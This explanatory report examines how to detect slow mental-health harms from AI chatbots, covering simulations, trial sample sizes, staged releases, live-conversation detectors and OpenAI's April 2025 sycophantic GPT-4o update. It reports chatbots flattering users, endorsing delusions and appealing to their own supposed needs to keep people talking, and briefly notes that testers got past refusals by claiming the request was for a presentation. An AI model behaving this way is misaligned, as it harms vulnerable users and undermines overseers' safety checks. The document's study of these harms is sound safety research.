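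Judges also make mistakes. The one in DelusionEval matched human labels 77.9% of the time. Human raters can disagree too. The students who rated the 30-day script at first agreed little on whether a chatbot had told the user to stop talking to it and get help (0.17 on a scale where 1 is perfect). After the researchers wrote stricter definitions, two coders agreed on 95.3% of a sample of replies, so much of the original disagreement probably came from the vague question.

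Sterna and colleagues spread 30 messages over 30 days, but neither the model nor the script changed between messages, so sending them all in an hour would probably have produced much the same replies. A real user might lose sleep, argue with his sister or stop going to work between messages, and that could change what he writes next. He might also write far more. Adam Raine's family alleges that he reached more than 300 chats a day, ten times what the simulated user sent in a month.

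### Test results beside 20,000 real conversations

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined both test results and real use of Ash, a chatbot designed for mental-health support. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. On published prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, Ash gave potentially harmful replies 6.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% to 52.0% for six general-purpose models. On two other tests, all the models scored too close to 100% to be told apart.

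The researchers then had a language model search 20,000 real conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Clinicians reviewed the flagged conversations that Ash's separate safety software had missed, and confirmed such signs in 80 of them. Ash itself had offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80. In a random sample of 600 conversations, clinicians found signs in six, and Ash had offered resources in all six.

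These results don't show that the tests overestimated the risk. The 6.2% figure measures harmful content in replies to difficult prompts, while the review of real conversations measured missing crisis resources. A reply can name a crisis line and still be harmful. Six successes out of six is weak evidence, because a chatbot that failed in 39% of such conversations would succeed six times in a row about one time in 20. The 77 out of 80 result is more informative because the safety software had already missed those cases.

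Real conversations contained things a test writer would be unlikely to invent. One user made up a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and the strength of the urge. The safety software missed later messages that used only the code, but Ash recognised them and offered crisis resources. A short test would miss this kind of problem because the dangerous message looks meaningless without the earlier ones.

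Stamatis and colleagues checked single sessions only for suicide and self-harm, and only among people who had agreed to share their data, so their study can't show how well a simulated month predicts a real one. To measure that, researchers would need to apply the same judge to simulated and real conversations of similar length, with users in similar states of mind.

### Which harms simulation can screen for

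Simulation is best suited to harms that begin with something the chatbot writes. Before release, a company could check whether a model starts endorsing a delusion after 20 messages, stops discouraging self-harm after 300, or threatens a teenager while role-playing a jealous sea captain. It could run the same scripts on the old and new versions and delay the release if the new one did worse. Harmful replies are useful evidence even if the simulated user is crude, because the model did write them. Passing the test is less reassuring, since real users will do things that the script left out.

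A simulation can't detect loneliness, dependence or lost skills, because these are changes in a person. It can only measure chatbot behaviours that studies of people have linked to them. For example, the trial by Kirk and colleagues found that warmer chatbots increased attachment over a month. Researchers couldn't have learned that from a simulation, but they could use one to check in minutes whether a new model is warmer than the last.

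Simulations also cannot estimate how many people a model will harm. If 5% of simulated conversations go wrong, the share among real users could be far higher or lower, depending on how many of them resemble the simulated users and how they react. None of these studies checked whether models with worse scores harm more people. A company could check this by comparing each version's score with the number of users who first show signs of delusion after its release. If worse scores coincided with more such users across several versions, a poor score would be a good reason to delay releasing the next version.

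## How many people a pre-release study would need

Simulations can't measure changes in people, so a company that wants to know whether a new model leaves users lonelier or makes them ill has to recruit volunteers. How many it needs depends mostly on whether the harm is a small change in many people or a serious change in a few.

### Significance and power

Suppose a company randomly gives half of its volunteers a new model and the other half its current one. After four weeks, the people with the new model are slightly lonelier. This difference could easily be due to chance, since no two groups of people are the same. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if, when both models have the same effect, a difference at least that large in either direction would occur less than 5% of the time.

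Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%, so they accept that one study in five will miss a real effect of that size.

Both ideas depend on the standard error, which is how far the measured difference typically falls from the true one. A difference is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all studies would measure a smaller one, so the power would be only 50%. For 80% power, the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or about 2.8 in total.

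The 80% target may be too low for safety. According to slides from the FDA, the US drug regulator, researchers typically base the size of trials on benefits rather than risks. To miss only one real harm in 20, a company would need about two-thirds more people.

### Small changes in many people

For an outcome that everyone can rate on a scale, such as loneliness, the standard error with n people in each group is

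√(2 ÷ n) standard deviations.

Fréget and colleagues planned to recruit 10,000 people for their French trial and expected 20% to drop out, which would leave 4,000 in each group. The standard error would then be √(2 ÷ 4,000), or 0.0224. Multiplying by 2.8 gives 0.063, which matches the minimum detectable effect in their plan of about 0.06 standard deviations.

The same formula, rearranged, gives the number of people for any effect:

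people per group = 2 × (2.8 ÷ effect)² ≈ 15.7 ÷ effect²

Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 1,570 people per group, and detecting one of 0.05 takes about 6,300, because halving the effect quadruples the number needed. If half the participants told to use the model never do, the average effect halves and the study needs four times as many people.

Fréget and colleagues call their estimate conservative because it doesn't adjust for how lonely people were at the start. People who are lonely in January are usually still lonely in February, so researchers can predict part of each person's final score from their first. Adjusting for the first score multiplies the number of people needed by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the first and last scores. With a correlation of 0.7, about half as many people would be enough.

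### Seeing a rare event once

A few thousand people are far too few for rare harms. If an event happens to a share p of people, the chance that it happens to none of n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

n ≈ 3 ÷ p.

A study therefore needs about 3 ÷ p people, where p is the event's true rate, to have a 95% chance of seeing the event at least once. If nobody among n people has the event, researchers can be 95% confident that the true rate is no more than 3 ÷ n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons, who were reporting series of operations with no deaths. The rule works for groups of more than 30 people.

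If a chatbot caused a psychotic episode in one user in 100,000, a company would need to study about 300,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. If it studied 3,000 and saw none, it could rule out only rates above one in 1,000. Among a billion users, that would still allow for up to a million episodes.

The million is an upper limit, so using it as a forecast would be a mistake. Suppose a company has tested its old model on 30,000 people and its new one on 300, with no episodes in either group. The upper limits are 0.01% and 1%, so the old model appears 100 times safer, but the only known difference is the number of people tested. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that such cautious limits can backfire when people use them in later decisions. They recommend combining the result with what is already known, which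 for a chatbot could include the record of earlier models. That gives a more useful estimate if the new model resembles the old ones.

The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995) sets modest numbers for drugs meant for long-term use against conditions that don't threaten life. It calls for about 1,500 people to take a new drug before approval, including 300 to 600 for six months and 100 for a year. If none of those 100 has a serious reaction, the true yearly rate is probably no more than 3%, by the rule of three. The guideline doesn't call for companies to measure reactions that affect fewer than one patient in 1,000.

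It does recommend larger or longer studies when there is reason to expect late harms, or when a drug might add to an already significant rate of illness or death. Both conditions would apply to chatbots. FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005) also recommends that the 1,500 include only people who took repeated doses, because many reactions don't appear after a single dose. By that standard, a volunteer who tried a chatbot for one session wouldn't count toward the 1,500.

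### Detecting a doubled rate

One case of a very unusual illness can be a warning by itself. The FDA gives severe liver injury as an example, because it rarely happens spontaneously. For events that are already fairly common among the people taking a drug, researchers need a control group to see whether the rate has risen. Suicide and psychosis occurred long before chatbots existed, so a few cases in a study of a new model would prove little without a control group.

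Suppose that E people have the event in the group with the current model, and that the new model doubles the rate, so that 2E have it in the other group. Counts of rare events typically vary by about the square root of the expected count. The standard error of the difference is therefore √(E + 2E), or √(3E). For 80% power, the difference has to be 2.8 times as large:

E = 2.8 × √(3E)

E = 3 × 2.8² ≈ 23.5

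The study needs about 24 events in one group and 47 in the other, however many people it takes to produce them. If the event happens to a share p of people during the study, that means

people per group ≈ 23.5 ÷ p.

OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. For signs this common, the study would need 23.5 ÷ 0.0007, or about 33,600 people per group. It could only compare models with each other, because people without a chatbot write no messages for a classifier to analyze.

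Deaths are much rarer. At a suicide rate of 10 per 100,000 people a year, the rate over four weeks is 10 × 4 ÷ 52, or 0.769 per 100,000. The study would need 23.5 ÷ 0.00000769, or about 3.1 million people per group. Following them for longer reduces the number:

| Length of study | Suicides expected per 100,000 people | People per group to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 0.77 | 3.1 million |
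| 12 weeks | 2.3 | 1.0 million |
| 6 months | 5 | 470,000 |
| 1 year | 10 | 235,000 |

Every study in the table requires 235,000 years of use in each group, so a longer study needs fewer participants but the same total observation time. It also delays the release by up to a year, and by then the company may have a newer model that it would rather test.

The table assumes that the new model doubles the risk from the first day. A slow-emerging harm wouldn't do that. If the risk doubled only after six weeks, a four-week study would find nothing however many people it enrolled. A 12-week study would see half the people's time at normal risk and half at double, an average increase of 50%. For a rate that rises to R times its original level, the number of events needed in the comparison group is

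E ≈ 7.84 × (R + 1) ÷ (R − 1)².

With R at 1.5, that is 78 events, and the 12-week study would need 3.4 million people per group instead of 1.0 million. Counting only deaths in the last six weeks would cut this to 2.0 million, but the researchers would have to know in advance when the harm began.

Small increases are practically impossible to detect. If chatbots added one case of psychosis to the 25 that would otherwise occur among 100,000 people in a year, R would be 1.04, and a trial would need to follow about 40 million people in each group for a year.

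For panels of a more realistic size, the formulas give these limits:

| People per group | Smallest detectable change on a scale | Rarest event with a 95% chance of appearing once | Rarest event whose doubling is detectable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.13 standard deviations | 1 in 330 | 1 in 43 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 standard deviations | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 430 |
| 100,000 | 0.013 standard deviations | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 4,300 |

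A panel with 10,000 people per group would be excellent for studying loneliness and milder dependence, but even the largest panel in the table would be too small for studying most of the kinds of tragedies described in the lawsuits.

### Suicides expected without any effect

The same base rates help readers interpret news reports and court cases. The worldwide suicide rate was 8.9 per 100,000 people in 2021, according to World Health Organization (WHO) figures reported in Global Issues' *‘Shift the narrative’ on suicide to prevent loss of 720,000 lives annually* (2025). That still seems to be the latest comparable estimate, since WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) describes its 2023 health estimates as forthcoming.

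ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in late 2025. At a suicide rate of 9 per 100,000 people a year, about 72,000 of them would die by suicide in a year, or nearly 1,400 a week, even if chatbots had no effect. Among a billion users, there would be 90,000 such deaths a year.

These are rough numbers. Global Issues reports that the suicide rate ranged from 4.0 per 100,000 in the Eastern Mediterranean to 11.5 in Africa. Using those rates would change the 72,000 to 32,000 or 92,000, respectively. The worldwide rate also includes young children, who rarely die by suicide and rarely use ChatGPT, so the rate among users could be higher. The death counts are also uncertain, because only 86 of 183 member states have death records good enough for WHO to use directly.

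Suppose that one in 1,000 ChatGPT users, or 800,000 people, talks to it for several hours a day. At average risk, about 72 of them would die by suicide each year. Their real risk is probably higher, since lonely and distressed people may be more likely to use a chatbot that much. Even if the chatbot did no harm, one would therefore expect several dozen suicides a year among people who had used it intensively for months.

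National statistics would also not reveal a small effect of chatbots on suicide, in either direction. If chatbots raised the suicide rate among users by 1%, they would cause 720 deaths a year. But the worldwide rate fell from 9.0 to 8.9 per 100,000 between 2019 and 2021, according to IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025). That is also a change of about 1%, and it happened before ChatGPT existed.

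### Recruiting people at higher risk

The most direct way to reduce the number of people needed is to recruit people for whom the event is more common, because that number depends on p. A previous suicide attempt is by far the strongest risk factor for suicide, according to WHO's *The Global Health Observatory*. For psychosis, a company could recruit people who have already had an episode. If 1.4% of them showed signs during the study instead of 0.07%, the study would need about 1,700 people per group instead of 33,600.

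Research on antidepressants shows that who takes part in a study matters as well as how many. *Risk of suicidality in clinical trials of antidepressants in adults* (Stone, Laughren and colleagues, 2009) combined 372 trials with 99,231 participants. Suicidal thoughts and behaviour were very rare among those taking the drugs for non-psychiatric conditions, according to HealthDay's *Suicidality Varies by Age in Adults on Antidepressants*, so those participants added little information despite their numbers. The risk also depended strongly on age and was highest in adults under 25. A company that recruited only 40-year-olds could therefore have enough participants and still miss the group most at risk.

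The company would be giving vulnerable people a new model that it suspects might harm them. This is easier to defend if the volunteers already use a chatbot and the new model has done at least as well as the current one in simulations. Researchers would also have to step in when someone deteriorated. If their intervention prevented half of the events in both groups, the study would need twice as many people.

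The results might not apply to anyone else, either. A model could be safe for people with a history of psychosis because it detects the signs in what they write, yet still harm someone like Mathias Habib, whose family says he had no history of mental illness. If one person in 50 qualified for the study, the company would also have to screen about 170,000 people to fill both groups.

### Earlier warning signs

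Researchers can also count a surrogate outcome, a more common event that tends to come before the harm. There may be more than 20 suicide attempts for each adult who dies by suicide, according to WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use*. If attempts were 20 times as common as deaths, and a model doubled both, a four-week study that counted attempts would need about 153,000 people per group, compared with 3.1 million for one that counted deaths.

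Drug researchers have relied on this approach. Stone and colleagues included attempted as well as completed suicide in their outcome. The earlier finding that antidepressants increased risk in children concerned suicidal thinking and behaviour, and it came from combining 24 short trials (FDA, 2006). No single trial of ordinary size could have found the increase reliably, but many companies had asked roughly similar questions, and a regulator had the data. Chatbot companies could combine their studies in the same way if they agreed on what to measure.

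A surrogate can mislead even when it is closely related to the harm. A chatbot that helps people talk about suicidal thoughts might increase the number who report them while reducing the number who die. A very agreeable chatbot might make a man feel calmer every evening while he stops seeing his friends. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, enjoyment fell while attachment grew, so enjoyment would have been a misleading surrogate.

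For some drugs, the FDA recommends tracking well-established markers of a known danger, such as an enzyme that indicates muscle damage in people taking statins. To establish a comparable marker for chatbots, researchers would have to show that models which raise the marker more also cause more of the eventual harm. A correlation between the marker and the harm across individuals isn't enough, because unhappy people may score highly on both regardless of what the model does. Sadness at losing access to a chatbot, lost sleep and firmer suspicions are all plausible candidates, but none has been shown to meet this standard.

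It still makes sense to measure these harms. The FDA warns that routine reporting of side effects can underestimate or miss problems with mood and thinking, and recommends using specific questionnaires to detect them. A volunteer is unlikely to report cancelling dinner with a sister as a side effect of a chatbot unless someone asks.

### Repeated measurements

Asking people the same question several times reduces the random variation in their answers. If r is the correlation between any two of a person's answers, the average of m answers has this share of the variance of a single one:

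(1 + (m − 1) × r) ÷ m

With four weekly surveys and a correlation of 0.5, the share is 0.625, so a study could use 37.5% fewer people. Each additional survey helps less, and even daily surveys could not reduce the number by more than half, because half of the variance comes from lasting differences between people.

But averaging is a poor way to look for harms that emerge slowly. Suppose a model makes people 0.1 standard deviations lonelier in the fourth week and has no effect before that. The average effect over the month is 0.025 standard deviations, and the study would need about 15,700 people per group to detect it. With the fourth survey alone, it would need 1,570. Researchers should compare how people change over the month, or decide beforehand to focus on the end of it.

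Frequent surveys also annoy people, who may drop out or answer carelessly. Someone asked every week whether she depends on her chatbot might start using it less, which would make the model look safer than it is. And repeating the survey doesn't reduce the number of people needed to study events such as death.

### Looking at the results early

In sequential analysis, researchers check the results at planned points and stop the study if the harm is already clear. This protects volunteers and can save a lot of time when a model is much worse than expected.

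Checking the results more than once during a study raises the risk of a false alarm. If researchers check five times at equal intervals and use the ordinary 5% threshold each time, a harmless model has about a 14% chance of producing a significant difference at some point. They can bring this back to 5% by using a threshold of about 1.6% at each check, but they must then plan for almost a quarter more people than a study with a single check at the end would need, in case the study runs its full length.

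Testing many outcomes also makes false positives more likely. With 20 independent outcomes and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A company that delayed a release after every such result would soon stop trusting its tests, but if it dismissed them all as chance, the study would be useless. Choosing two or three main outcomes in advance avoids most of this problem, though it risks leaving out the outcome that matters.

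Early checks are least reliable for slow harms. A good result after two weeks may mean only that any harm hasn't had time to appear, so a study could reasonably stop early if it finds harm, but not because the assistant seems safe so far.

### Volunteers and dropouts

All these figures depend on the assumption that volunteers resemble other users, which is probably false. Someone who suspects that companies are spying on him is unlikely to let one read his chats and send him a weekly questionnaire.

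If people prone to psychosis were half as likely to volunteer as everyone else, signs that appear in 0.07% of users would appear in about 0.035% of volunteers. In a study with 33,600 people per group, the expected number of cases with the current model would fall from 24 to 12, and the power to detect a doubling would fall from 80% to about 51%. Researchers could compensate by continuing the study until they had counted about 70 cases in total. But recruiting more people could not make up for the absence of those most at risk if they never volunteered.

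The company could match the panel to its users by age, sex and hours of use, and give more weight to groups with too few volunteers. It can't adjust for suspicion or loneliness unless it knows how common they are among people who declined to join.

Dropout also increases the number of people a study must recruit. If 20% drop out, as Fréget and colleagues assumed, a study that needs 33,600 people per group at the end must start with 42,000. At the 63% dropout rate of the Character.AI survey, it would need to start with about 91,000.

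Recruiting more people doesn't help if those who become unwell are the ones who drop out. If the new model doubled the number of people who became unwell, but half of them stopped answering, and nobody dropped out of a comparison group of the same size, both groups would report the same number of cases.

Fréget and colleagues planned to use Lee bounds to check how much uneven dropout could change their results. If 82% of one group finishes and only 80% of the other, researchers remove 2.4% of the finishers from the first group. They calculate the result twice, once without the people who scored highest and once without those who scored lowest. This is useful for loneliness, because everyone has a score. But for a sign that appears in 0.07% of people, the 2.4% could include every case, so a two-point difference in dropout would be enough to leave the result completely uncertain.

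## Opt-in panels, staged release and monitoring after release

A company can look for slow harms before release by giving the new model to volunteers, during release by limiting it to a small share of users, and afterwards by monitoring everyone. In outline, the designs would work like this:

| | Opt-in panel | Staged release | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Volunteers, randomly given the new or the current model | A random 1% of users, and another 1% who keep the old model | All users |
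| What researchers measure | Loneliness, dependence, time with other people, hours of use | Risky replies, hours of use, complaints | The same, plus incident reports and, with consent, health records |
| When | At the start, after two weeks and after four | Throughout each stage | For months |
| What would stop or reverse the release | A possible harm above an agreed limit | Clearly worse results than with the old model | A rise that more users or more reporting can't explain |
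| Who sees the data | Independent researchers, who give the company totals | The company | The company, with totals for outsiders |

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update that made GPT-4o more flattering passed most of the usual checks, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It generally did well on stored test questions, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test (a comparison of versions on different groups of live users) seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before launch said it "felt" slightly off.

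None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. The company had to choose between good figures and a few testers' impressions, and it relied on the figures.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a less flattering account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four of them said users of the winning version, which employees called HH, were more likely to come back every day. Three said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

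Whether users return every day is a bad measure of success here because people who are becoming dependent on a chatbot also do so, and this harm may have been counted as a benefit in the A/B test.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it on Friday. By Sunday, the company could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

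OpenAI withdrew HH within five days, which is fast, but the model's flattery was hard to miss. The late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had complained about "the last couple of" updates, which included the March version. The episode is therefore a weaker natural experiment than it seems, because users had HH for only a few days and had a less sycophantic version, but still a sycophantic one, before and after it.

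### What a four-week panel could have added

Suppose OpenAI had held HH back and given it to half of 3,140 volunteers for four weeks, while the other half kept the March version. The panel might have found an effect similar to the one in the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which people with a flattering chatbot became less satisfied with their human interactions than people with a neutral one. The uneasy testers would then have had a figure to weigh against the A/B test results.

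The panel would also have been a slow way to catch HH. A direct test for sycophancy would have been much quicker, and Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The panel would have been more useful for the March version, whose flattery was mild enough for OpenAI to go back to it, but only if researchers had compared that version with an older model. If every update is slightly worse than the one before and researchers compare each only with its predecessor, every update can pass while the total harm grows. A third group using a fixed older model would prevent this.

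The company would also need to decide in advance what result stops a release. It would be better to release a model only if the study rules out an increase in loneliness above some limit, such as 0.1 standard deviations, than to stop a release only if the study finds a statistically significant increase. The second rule rewards companies for running small studies. With 1,570 people in each group, the margin of error is about 0.07 standard deviations, so a measured harm of 0.05 would not be significant and the company would release the model, although the true harm could be as large as 0.12. With 10,000 people in each group, the margin shrinks to about 0.03 and the same result would stop the release. Under the first rule, with a limit of 0.1, the company could release the model after the large study but not after the small one.

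Safety rules can exclude the people it is most important to study. *Beyond Her* (2026), a 14-day study of role-play companions, excluded anyone with a prior medical or psychological diagnosis to protect them. A panel that accepts such people needs someone to watch over them. In a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth, staff monitored every message in near real time and stepped in when necessary, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

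Panels needn't be expensive. Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, paid participants $20 an hour. At that rate, paying 3,140 people for an hour of surveys would cost about $63,000. Even a very small trial can help. Before the main study, the team ran a two-day pilot with 119 people, noticed the model escalating the emotional content of some conversations, and rewrote its instructions.

No AI company appears to have published a multi-week user study that it ran before releasing a model, though some may have run one privately. The closest is the four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, which used a product that was already public. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, by Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, describes a five-week study at Microsoft, which also used assistants already available to the public. The DeepMind study lasted five days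 and compared ways of personalising a model, but did not test whether a model should be released.

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would sometimes add an opt-in "alpha" phase for users who wanted to give direct feedback. This phase would be a panel only if it had a comparison group and lasted long enough for slow harms to appear. Enthusiasts who tried the GPT-4o update for a few days might have liked it, as the A/B testers did.

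### Staged release

For an assistant with 1.2 billion weekly users, 1% of users is 12 million people, nearly four times the number needed to detect a doubled suicide rate in four weeks. At the worldwide average rate, about 80 of those 12 million would die by suicide in those four weeks.

The company wouldn't know about those deaths, because it can see messages but not hospital admissions or death certificates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in early 2025 OpenAI was not even searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

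Each stage would also have to last as long as the harm takes to appear. OpenAI took two days to give HH to everyone. Keeping the release at 1% of users for a month would have exposed far fewer people. It would also have left a fair comparison group if the company had chosen both groups at random.

### Linking use to health records

To learn about hospital admissions and deaths, researchers would have to link chatbot accounts to health records. Users would first agree to this separately from the ordinary terms of service. The company would then randomly assign each user a model and send an independent research body the user's identity, model version and weekly hours of use, but no messages. That body would match users to their hospital and death records and publish totals for each group, without ever showing the company anyone's medical history.

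If 5% of the people in each of two groups of 12 million opted in, each group would have 600,000 volunteers. That would be enough to detect a doubled suicide rate in about five months. The main difficulty is finding 1.2 million volunteers in places with usable records. Denmark, for example, has national health registers but only about six million inhabitants.

Asking for consent before assigning the models keeps the comparison fair, even if the people who agree are unusual. Consent can also become out of date. The man with the grey car might agree in January, while he is well, and discover in March that a technology company has been sharing his details so that strangers can look up his hospital visits. He would be right, which could make his other suspicions seem more plausible. The study would have to remind people what they had agreed to and let them leave easily.

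### Detectors on live conversations

Companies could also make better use of the messages they already have. Akpinar and colleagues, at Microsoft, argue that monitoring should measure risky behaviour by the chatbot, since harm to the user isn't visible in the text. Their detector checks each reply for eight behaviours. Four are claims to be conscious or human-like. The other four are appealing to its supposed needs to keep someone talking, presenting itself as better than human company, promising to agree unconditionally, and helping the user invade someone else's privacy.

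The detector was trained on 47,062 replies from three models, using prompts and labels produced by other language models. A small classifier first picks out suspicious replies, and a large language model then checks only those. On human-labelled replies, 86% of the detector's flags were correct and it found 76% of the real cases, averaged across the eight behaviours. In a sample of ordinary chats, the classifier cut the large model's checking by about 97%.

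The results were less consistent on unfamiliar conversations. On a small set of delusional chats, 97% of the flags were correct. On Replika conversations, an estimated 76% were correct, with a wide margin of error, compared with 38% for the small classifier alone. The researchers checked only flagged replies in both sets, so nobody knows how many cases the detector missed. Role-play was a particular problem, as the large model alone flagged 27% of Replika's replies for claiming a body, and most of those contained stage directions between asterisks.

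The published rates for ordinary chats also look inconsistent, and one of them may be wrong. The detector flags a reply only if the large model flags it too, yet the detector flagged 1.5% of replies and the large model alone flagged 0.4%.

In a staged release, a new model may write in a style unfamiliar to the detector, so a fall in flagged replies might only mean that the detector missed more of the replies it should have flagged. To check this, people would need to label a sample of the new model's test replies before each release.

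Akpinar and colleagues did not test whether users who receive more flagged replies come to more harm, and they call that test the most important next step. They also warn against using the flags to judge individual users. But slow harms happen to individuals, so a company would still have to add up the flags for each account, as OpenAI did with its heavy voice users. It could then report only how many accounts pass a certain total.

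Counting by conversation can also make a chatbot look worse than it was. Stamatis and colleagues found three self-harm conversations in which the mental-health chatbot Ash offered no crisis resources, but in two of these cases the user got them in another session.

### The comparison with drug safety

Drug companies usually test a new medicine on a few dozen people, then a few hundred, then a few thousand. After approval, regulators and companies watch for harms that the trials were too small or short to find. Chatbot companies could follow the same sequence with simulations, a panel, a staged release and monitoring.

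The comparison with drugs is weakest after release. A prescription leaves an entry in a patient's medical record, so researchers can later compare people who took the drug with people who didn't. Chatbot use usually doesn't appear in medical records, so outsiders who monitor for harm rely heavily on news stories and other public reports.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain why counts of such reports mislead. A count can rise because more people use chatbots, because journalists report more cases, or because chatbots have become more dangerous. They searched an incident database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But some entries describe many people, so their estimate of the number of cases was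 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Most of that increase probably comes from a few entries, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its users. They recommend estimating use and harm separately, and not naming a trend when the data are too poor.

On November 6, 2025, the FDA's advisers discussed chatbots that treat mental illness. The meeting did not cover general-purpose assistants, because their makers don't offer them as treatments. By then, the agency had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that used AI, but none that used generative AI for mental health.

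FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) reports that, for a hypothetical prescription chatbot for depression, the advisers wanted trials that excluded as few people as possible and compared the chatbot with something better than a waiting list. The summary adds that monitoring after approval should mirror the evidence from before approval and follow trends over time. For a version available without a prescription, the advisers also wanted high-quality trials by independent investigators over a substantial period. A company's own A/B test would fall far short of that standard.

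Speakers disagreed about updates. Diana Zuckerman, of the National Center for Health Research, said that evaluating constantly changing systems is nearly impossible, especially for an agency with limited resources. Nicholas Jacobson, who led the Therabot work, thought developers should keep testing their own systems while the FDA audits how they do it. Jacobson's proposal is more practical, but it works only if auditors can see unfavourable results.

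### Models that change faster than studies finish

AI companies can reasonably object that their models don't last long enough to study. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on July 24, 2026, and Opus 5.5 on September 22, 60 days later. A twelve-week study that started when Opus 5 was released would have ended 24 days after Opus 5.5 came out. Even a model that keeps its name may change. GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for 21 months, but OpenAI gave it five major updates in roughly its first year, or about one every ten weeks.

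One reply is to test families of models, or traits they share. For example, Kirk and colleagues' results for warmth probably still apply, at least roughly, to a later model that is about as warm. Applying earlier results to a later model is riskier when several things change together. OpenAI thinks that changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to make HH sycophantic.

A company could also keep a standing panel of users, so that it wouldn't have to recruit people for every model. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026) shows how a company might start one. New users of Ash could agree during sign-up to let researchers use their data, and the app then offered them a short questionnaire every two weeks, starting with their first session. The study included only people who answered at both the start and week four, so it left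 out anyone who had quit or become too unwell to reply. A company running a standing panel would have to follow up with those people. It would also need to keep adding new users, because people who have spent a year with older models may react differently.

The best answer to the objection is for the company to release the new model on time but keep a random 1% of users on the old one for twelve weeks as a control group. This would use some computing power and annoy people who want the new model. Keeping users on the old model would be wrong if it had a dangerous fault that the new one fixed.

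Researchers can still create a control group after a product's full release by asking some users to stop using it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The two-week group ended up less lonely and spent more time with other people, and the difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they went back to AI. Most participants mainly used AI for productivity, and some of those who gave it up said they had asked other people for help instead. The effect on loneliness was small (a coefficient of −0.10, p = 0.03), and everyone knew which group they were in, so the result needs repeating. Because participants gave up AI assistants in general, this design also can't show whether one model is worse than another.

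By week twelve, withdrawing a model can itself hurt people. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that some users grieve when a companion's personality changes. Some ChatGPT users felt they had lost a friend when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. A company that gets a bad result that late could first stop offering the model to new users, who aren't yet attached to it.

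## How companies, lawmakers and regulators responded

Since 2025, companies have retrained models, reminded users to take breaks, given parents more control and, in one case, stopped teenagers from chatting freely. Lawmakers have since made some of these steps compulsory. Most of the measures apply to a single reply or session, but a few limit what can build up over weeks.

### OpenAI's model update of October 2025

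In August 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as teenagers and rated more than half of ChatGPT's 1,200 replies as dangerous. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave alarming advice on drugs, eating disorders* reports that when the chatbot refused to answer, the researchers could easily get the information by saying it was for a presentation.

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3, after consulting more than 170 mental-health experts. OpenAI published three kinds of evidence that the new version was safer:

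| Subject | Acceptable replies in automated tests | Fall in bad replies in those tests | Estimated fall in real use | Fall according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 27% to 92% | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% to 91% | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 97% | 94% | About 80% | 42% |

OpenAI's own software produced the automated scores by grading replies in more than 1,000 deliberately hard conversations on each subject, so the scores don't describe ordinary use. OpenAI recruited the clinicians, who reviewed about 1,800 replies and agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

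The clinicians found the smallest improvement, although they compared the new model with GPT-4o, which should have given more poor replies than the August version of GPT-5. OpenAI had already said that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental-health emergencies. If the October update removed 65% of those that remained, the total fall would be 1 − 0.75 × 0.35, or about 74%, but the clinicians found a fall of 39%. They judged unusually hard conversations, which could explain the gap. The software also grades replies against OpenAI's written definitions of a good reply, which OpenAI used to train the model, so its grades may be more lenient than a psychiatrist's.

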